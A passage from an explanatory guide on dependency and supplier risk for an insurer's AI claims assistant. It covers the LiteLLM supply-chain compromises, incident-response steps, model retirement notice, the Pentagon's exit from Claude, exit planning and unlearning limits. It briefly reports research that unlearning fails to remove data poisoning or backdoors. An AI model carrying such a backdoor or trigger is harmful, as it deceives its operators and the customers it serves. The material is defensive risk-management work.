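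The March attack on LiteLLM shows why a supplier's silence should count as a reason for concern. Proulx (2026) describes how the attackers used a maintainer's account to suppress the public warning. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, they flooded the warning with automated messages at 12:44 UTC, less than an hour after the malware was identified, and closed it as "not planned". The malicious versions were probably still available on PyPI at the time. An operator that checked only LiteLLM's page could have concluded that the problem was not real.

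The engineer on duty should be able to disable any dependency without asking permission, but turning it back on should take two people. If a shutdown is a mistake, handlers lose some hours of work, which is usually much less harmful than leaving a thief with access to the insurer's claims account.

### The steps for disabling a dependency

The order below suits a package that may have stolen credentials.

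1. **Block the version.** The engineer bars its hash from the insurer's internal package and image stores. Otherwise an automated system may reinstall it on a new server while staff are cleaning the old one.
2. **Cut network access.** The affected machines stay switched on but can no longer send or receive anything. Shutting them down could erase evidence held in memory.
3. **Withdraw credentials.** Staff cancel each key with the service that issued it, working from a clean machine. Keys that can move money or create other keys come first.
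4. **Remove derived copies.** These include stored images, backups and copies on employees' computers. For a model, they also include quantised versions and merges. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that after PyPI deleted the March versions, copies remained available on the servers that speed up its downloads.
5. **Rebuild affected machines.** Staff save a copy of each disk for investigators, then set the machine up again from a clean image with an earlier approved version and new keys.
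6. **Move to a reduced service.** The system returns with fewer permissions and more human checking until the owner is satisfied that it is safe.

Disabling a hosted service takes fewer steps, but the credentials to revoke may be less obvious. If the insurer revokes its key for the payments plugin, the assistant can no longer request payments. But the payments company can still draw on the claims account, so the insurer must also ask its bank to cancel the company's authority to do so. The classifier's adapter has no keys to revoke, and the insurer sends every claim to a handler.

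### Why uninstalling is not enough

Uninstalling or rolling back a malicious package does not stop an attacker from using the credentials it has already stolen. The October release collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model-provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Singh found that it also started a background program that repeated the theft every hour and could download further code. Deleting the package would not necessarily stop that program or remove what it had downloaded.

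*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, but rebuilding the machine is safer because the operator does not have to find every malicious one.

Stolen credentials can cause trouble long after the malware is gone. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious March releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. The releases had been on PyPI for only a few hours, but data from the attack leaked online in August, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

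People usually have to replace more keys than they expect. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* includes keys in settings files, cloud services and server management software. CircleCI's *Reminder* adds secrets that an automated build system passes to a program while it runs. Dholakia and Jaffer report that after the March attack, LiteLLM also replaced "adjacent" keys, those close to the affected ones.

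Changing passwords may not be enough either. The GitHub tokens stolen in October had been issued after their owners completed two-factor login, so, according to LiteLLM, GitHub did not ask the attacker for a second factor even before sensitive actions. Staff also need to cancel such tokens, then search the access logs for anything the attacker did with them.

If the gateway could reach only the model provider, the malware might not have been able to send the keys anywhere. The insurer should still replace the keys unless its network logs clearly show that the malware sent nothing out.

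### A timed drill on the gateway

The insurer can rehearse these steps to find out whether they work. In this invented drill, staff learn at 10:00 on a Tuesday that a gateway release is malicious. It passed every approval check and has been running for nine days. Only the malware is simulated, so staff revoke real keys.

| Step | Minutes | Running total | What engineers did | What claims staff did |
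|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the warning | 14 | 14 | Matched the hash to two gateway servers and a test machine | Worked normally |
| Block the version | 6 | 20 | Barred the hash from both internal stores | Heard that the assistant was about to stop |
| Cut network access | 5 | 25 | Isolated all three machines | Put new claims in a queue and phoned customers with urgent ones |
| Withdraw credentials | 47 | 72 | Revoked ten keys in 21 minutes; the payments key took another 26 | Made urgent payments through the bank's website |
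| Remove derived copies | 38 | 110 | Deleted two stored images and a copy on a developer's laptop | Began checking letters sent in the past nine days |
| Rebuild machines | 95 | 205 | Installed the previous approved version with new keys | Continued with urgent claims and old letters |
| Start the reduced service | 30 | 235 | Tested 20 invented claims, then turned the assistant back on without the payments plugin | Began reading every draft letter and making every payment by hand |

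The drill took just under four hours. At 1,000 letters a week, about 25 claims arrive each working hour, so about 88 arrived while the assistant was off. Handlers dealt first with customers who were stranded abroad or could not live in their homes, and told the others to expect a delay.

The payments key was the most dangerous of the eleven, but staff revoked it last because the only person who could cancel it was in a meeting. LiteLLM had a similar problem in October, when it had to wake the people who could remove the malicious images. The insurer should let a second person cancel the payments key and put that key at the top of the list.

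The 72 minutes it took to revoke all the keys matter more than the total. In October, LiteLLM learned of the attack about 80 minutes after the upload. An operator that heard at the same time and worked as fast as the insurer would have revoked its last key about two and a half hours after the upload. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. In the drill, however, the malware had been running for nine days, so the insurer would have to assume that someone had already used the keys.

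A malicious gateway could also have altered letters or copied medical reports. About 1,300 letters would have gone out in nine days, and handlers should first check those that refused a claim. The insurer's legal team would need to decide quickly whether to notify the data protection regulator, because UK law allows 72 hours to report a notifiable breach.

The reduced service is worth preparing because it saves labour. If a handler needs five minutes to check a draft and 20 minutes to write a letter from scratch, 1,000 letters a week take about 83 hours with the assistant and 333 without it. The insurer could probably find the two or three handlers needed to check drafts, but not the nine needed to write every letter from scratch.

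The insurer should repeat the drill every six months and hold at least one drill at night without warning. Staff will then find out whether the phone numbers work, whether the deputies can log in and whether anyone can reach the bank at that hour.

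## Replacing a dependency and leaving a supplier

After the drill, the insurer went back to the same gateway and suppliers, but an operator can't always do that. *Substitution* means replacing a dependency with a tested alternative, and *exit* means ending reliance on its supplier altogether. The insurer's record includes an estimate that leaving its hosted language model would take about ten weeks, but nobody has rehearsed this.

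### Why operators have to leave

| Reason | Likely warning | A substitute that may not help |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retires the model | Two weeks to six months | An older model from the same supplier |
| The price rises | Until the contract comes up for renewal | A reseller of the same model |
| The supplier fails or changes hands | Possibly none | A service that depends on the same supplier |
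| The supplier cuts the operator off | Possibly days | Another product from the same supplier |
| A law or government order forbids the model | None to several months | The same model from another host |
| The operator loses confidence in the model | As long as the operator can tolerate | A model fine-tuned or distilled from it |

A supplier can cut off a customer even when the customer has paid its bills. In June 2025 Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models. TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* (2025) connects the decision with reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was buying Windsurf. Windsurf could still reach the models through other hosts with limited capacity. A second host would not have helped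 if a government had banned the models, so an operator should check its substitute against each reason in the table.

### Notice before a hosted model retires

Model retirement is the most predictable reason to leave. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. It can also shorten these notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

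OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and gives no reason for the shorter period on its deprecation page. A customer on the OpenAI Developer Community forum described the shutdown as "without required notice". OpenAI may have put these models in a different class, but its published examples of specialised variants don't include them.

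Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. The five announcements in 2026 that set a retirement date gave 60 to 62 days. The insurer needs about 70, so if its provider gave the same notice, it would lose the old model before the new one was fully in place.

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it may retire each current model, usually a year after release. An operator can put that date in the dependency's record and start looking for a replacement before any notice arrives. The dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, which have their own schedules. Anthropic emails notices to customers who use its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

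Other providers define notice differently. An older copy of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives the earliest possible shutdown date for each stable model, and Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to the terms of service for the length of notice. Microsoft warned in 2025 that some models on its Azure cloud have a retirement date but no deprecation period before it. An operator should therefore record the date that applies to its contract and platform.

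### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, had to make a much larger exit in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into products they sold to the military. One was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs to help analysts sort intelligence.

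The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, except that some, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and within days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products from all systems within 180 days.

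Some civilian agencies had almost no time to replace Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March, three days after the order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An operator that keeps the records described earlier would already have had this information.

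The military took about seven months to replace Anthropic's tools. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in early October that the Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The replacements came from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

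It is hard to judge how well the replacements work. Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the designation, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have a stake in the result, and neither statement is a measurement. Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its competitors.

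The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic has over a model it has already delivered. Michael warned in a memo that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the two restrictions were purely contractual. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

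Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. The court set aside one designation but accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that a supplier will manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good motives. It added that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception,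 not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the second designation remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request.

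A customer of a banned supplier cannot rely on the courts to act in time. The California ruling came less than a week before the military's 180-day deadline, by which time most of the work had probably already moved. The appeals court's point about old versions also applies to any operator that pins a model. Pinning prevents unwanted changes, but the operator will eventually need a newer version from a supplier it still accepts.

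### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs consider this trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

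The report acknowledges that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. A company that runs the weights on its own machines also doesn't have to send its data to the developer, and the developer can't retire the model, raise its price or cut the company off. For four of the six reasons in the first table, a downloaded Chinese model is therefore a safer choice than a hosted American one. It is a worse choice if the main worry is a legal ban or a hidden trigger that tests might miss.

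The chairs could well be right that removal would take years for American industry as a whole. An open-weight model can spread through fine-tuned versions and through suppliers that don't disclose their base model, as Cursor initially didn't. The Pentagon's seven months were for removing one company's products, which its contracts named. A single operator that has recorded the lineage of its models should need months, most of them for testing replacements.

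### What does not transfer

Much of the work an operator puts into a model is specific to that model. An operator that switches models can usually keep the raw material but has to redo what it built from that material.

| Item | What the operator can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions, if it has its own copy | Wording, order and format that suited the old model |
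| Adapter | The training examples and settings | The training, on the new base model |
| Index | The passages and their access rules | Every vector |
| Stored conversations | The visible messages, if the supplier exports them | Records of tool calls in the supplier's format; any hidden reasoning is usually lost |
| Safety tests | The test cases and grading rules | Every result, and the baseline for detecting later changes |

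The reason an adapter doesn't transfer is mathematical. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Those numbers were trained to correct one particular W. The adapter will not load on a new model whose matrices have a different size, and even if the sizes match, it will apply a correction meant for the old model. The insurer's contract with the outside firm should therefore give the insurer the training settings and code as well as the adapter, so that another firm could repeat the work on a new base model.

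A supplier may also close the service that stores an operator's work. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompts and Evals, its service for testing models, on 30 November 2026. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. Existing active customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. An operator should keep its prompts, test cases and past results in its own files.

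Even a monitoring method may not work with a replacement model. The insurer's daily check with tied prompts needs a temperature of zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. If the insurer moved to one of those models, it could not run this check and would have to rely more on grading letters.

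### The same prompt on a different model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but this overstates any decline in programming ability, because the newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The prompt had asked for code alone, and the marks stopped the code from running. An operator's software can fail for the same reason if it expects answers in a fixed layout.

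Small details of a prompt can also matter more than its content. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and one model's accuracy on a task changed by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so a prompt refined over months may work no better on a new model than a newly written prompt.

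Both studies used models that are now several years old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. The insurer should still test a substitute twice, first with the old prompt and then after a few days' work on a new one. The first result shows how the substitute would perform in a sudden switch. The second is a fairer basis for choosing between suppliers, since the old prompt favours the old model.

### Withdrawing a dataset

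An operator can stop using a dataset in an afternoon, but that will not change the models already trained on it. The effects can spread widely, as they did with LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to online images with captions. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION-5B dataset contained more than 3,000 entries for suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the whole dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete the same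 links.

This repaired the list but not the models. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures. By then people had downloaded and adapted the model many times, and nobody could recall those copies. An operator in this position has three options.

*Retraining* from scratch without the bad examples is the only option that reliably removes their influence. The work involved depends on the model. The insurer's adapter took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A single processor sustaining 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could repeat that in about 19 hours, though checking the data and testing the result would take much longer. The insurer could not retrain the open-weight base model, because its developer has not disclosed the training data and the computing would cost far too much.

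*Unlearning* means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. It is much cheaper than retraining a large model, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can reverse the change. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that several methods also failed to remove the effects of poisoned examples. An operator waiting for a replacement model could use unlearning to make the current one less likely to repeat a text, but should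 not rely on it to remove a backdoor.

*Ordered deletion* is a legal remedy that can stop a company from profiting from data it misused. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Such an order works less well once copies of a model's weights have spread to people it doesn't cover.

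None of these options helps an operator that doesn't know which of its models were trained on the data. The insurer could withdraw version 3 of its adapter along with the purchased claims only because its records connected the two.

### Exit duties and switching rights in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside IT service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit plan that it documents, tests sufficiently and reviews periodically. The plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers.

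DORA also requires contracts to make the supplier return the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also keep providing the service during an adequate transition period. These terms would help in a commercial dispute, but less so if a government banned the service or the supplier no longer had the staff to run it.

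The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch suppliers. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the supplier erases it. From 12 January 2027, suppliers can no longer charge for switching.

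The Data Act's right to export data covers what the customer puts in and gets out, but not the supplier's trade secrets, so a customer could not use it to demand a hosted model's weights. The law also doesn't require a supplier to keep an old model available. Its definition of a covered service was written for cloud computing and probably includes many hosted models, but an operator should settle in its contract whether its service is covered. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services, so operators should check the current text.

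Neither law covers the insurer's British business, though an EU subsidiary would have to follow DORA. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly expects British insurers to plan for both an orderly exit and a *stressed exit*, such as one that follows a supplier's failure (*Outsourcing and third party risk management*, 2021).

### The insurer's exit plan

Suppose the company behind the insurer's hosted language model also made its embedding model, and the insurer has to stop using both. Replacing either one is a material change, so the plan includes full approval.

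| Days | Step | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | Choose a substitute, review its supplier and sign a contract | The legal team has approved sending medical reports to the new supplier |
| 22–31 | Rewrite the prompts; rebuild the index at the same time | Fifty trial claims run without errors and the index passes its test |
| 32–41 | Run the acceptance test | Every result is within limits that the owner signed beforehand |
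| 42–55 | Run both models on every routine claim, but send only the old model's letters | Handlers have explained every serious disagreement |
| 56–62 | Let the new model handle 30% of claims | No result has crossed a limit |
| 63–70 | Move the remaining claims and revoke the old key | The old supplier receives nothing |
| 71–100 | Get data back and have the supplier delete its copies | The supplier has confirmed deletion in writing |

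The **acceptance test** needs more claims than the test for an ordinary update. Two suppliers' models may have few mistakes in common, so the insurer should plan for the 880 claims calculated earlier. It already has grades for the old model's letters on 600 of them. At five minutes a letter, handlers need about 73 hours to grade the new model's 880 letters and another 23 to grade the old model's letters for the other 280 claims. The insurer should generate those 280 letters on the first day, because it can't do so after the old model is retired.

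During **parallel running**, the new model must send its payment requests to a dummy server, or customers will receive their money twice. Over two weeks, the insurer can automatically compare the two models' payment decisions on about 2,000 claims, while handlers read only the letters where the models disagree and a random sample of the rest. Two suppliers will hold customers' medical details during this time, so the insurer should tell its data protection staff beforehand.

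**Data return** includes anything the insurer cannot recreate, such as logs of what the model received and wrote. The insurer may need these logs if a customer complains next year about a letter the old model wrote. The deletion request should cover backups, subcontractors' copies and any examples the supplier kept for its own testing. The insurer has no technical way to verify the deletion, so the contract should let it ask for evidence and claim damages if the supplier's confirmation of deletion proves false.

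### Rebuilding the index

The insurer can keep its 4 million passages but needs new vectors for all of them. At an average of 400 tokens a passage, that is

4,000,000 × 400 = 1.6 billion tokens

At 1 million tokens a minute, the new embedding model would need 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours. If a hosted embedding service allowed the insurer only 100,000 tokens a minute, the same job would take 11 days and overrun the plan. The insurer should ask about rate limits before choosing a replacement.

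The insurer builds the new index alongside the old one and records the passages that staff add, change or delete in the meantime, so that it can make the same changes to both. It keeps the old rules for splitting documents into passages, because if it changed them too, it could not tell which change had caused a difference in the results.

The test uses, say, 300 past questions for which handlers have marked the correct passage. The insurer counts how often each index returns that passage among its first ten results. It then has to switch the index at the same moment as the model that converts questions into vectors. If only one changed, the search would return more or less random text, which the language model might still turn into a convincing letter.

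### When notice is too short

The plan takes 70 days to stop sending anything to the old supplier. With 60 days' notice, the old model would become unavailable during the limited release. The insurer could move every claim to the new model on day 60 and have handlers read each letter for the remaining ten days, which would take about 83 hours of staff time a week. The 90 days' notice the insurer wants in its contract would avoid this.

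A sudden cut-off is much worse because, with no substitute ready, handlers would have to write every letter until the new model could take over. At 333 hours a week and £30 an hour, that would cost about £10,000 a week.

The table compares three levels of preparation, using invented prices. The insurer could contract with a standby supplier and test its model once a year, or use that model daily for a small share of claims and test it every quarter.

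| Preparation | Cost per year | What happens after a sudden cut-off | Cost of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Ten weeks of letters by hand | £100,000 |
| Standby with an annual test | £4,500 | Two weeks by hand, then three weeks of checking every draft | £27,500 |
| Standby in daily use | £20,000 | Three weeks of checking every draft | £7,500 |

The annual test saves £72,500 per cut-off, so it pays for itself if the chance of one is above about 6% a year. Moving from the annual test to daily use costs another £15,500 a year and saves only £20,000 more per cut-off. On labour costs alone, that would be worthwhile only if the insurer expected a cut-off in more than three years out of four.

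These sums assume that the insurer could find nine extra handlers immediately, which it probably couldn't. Customers stranded abroad would wait longer for their money as a result, and the insurer might reasonably pay to use the standby daily to avoid that. For most operators, though, a signed contract and an annual test are the best place to start. The test should include running a few real claims through the standby, with a handler checking each letter, because an expired key or an exhausted spending limit may not show up until someone tries to use the service.
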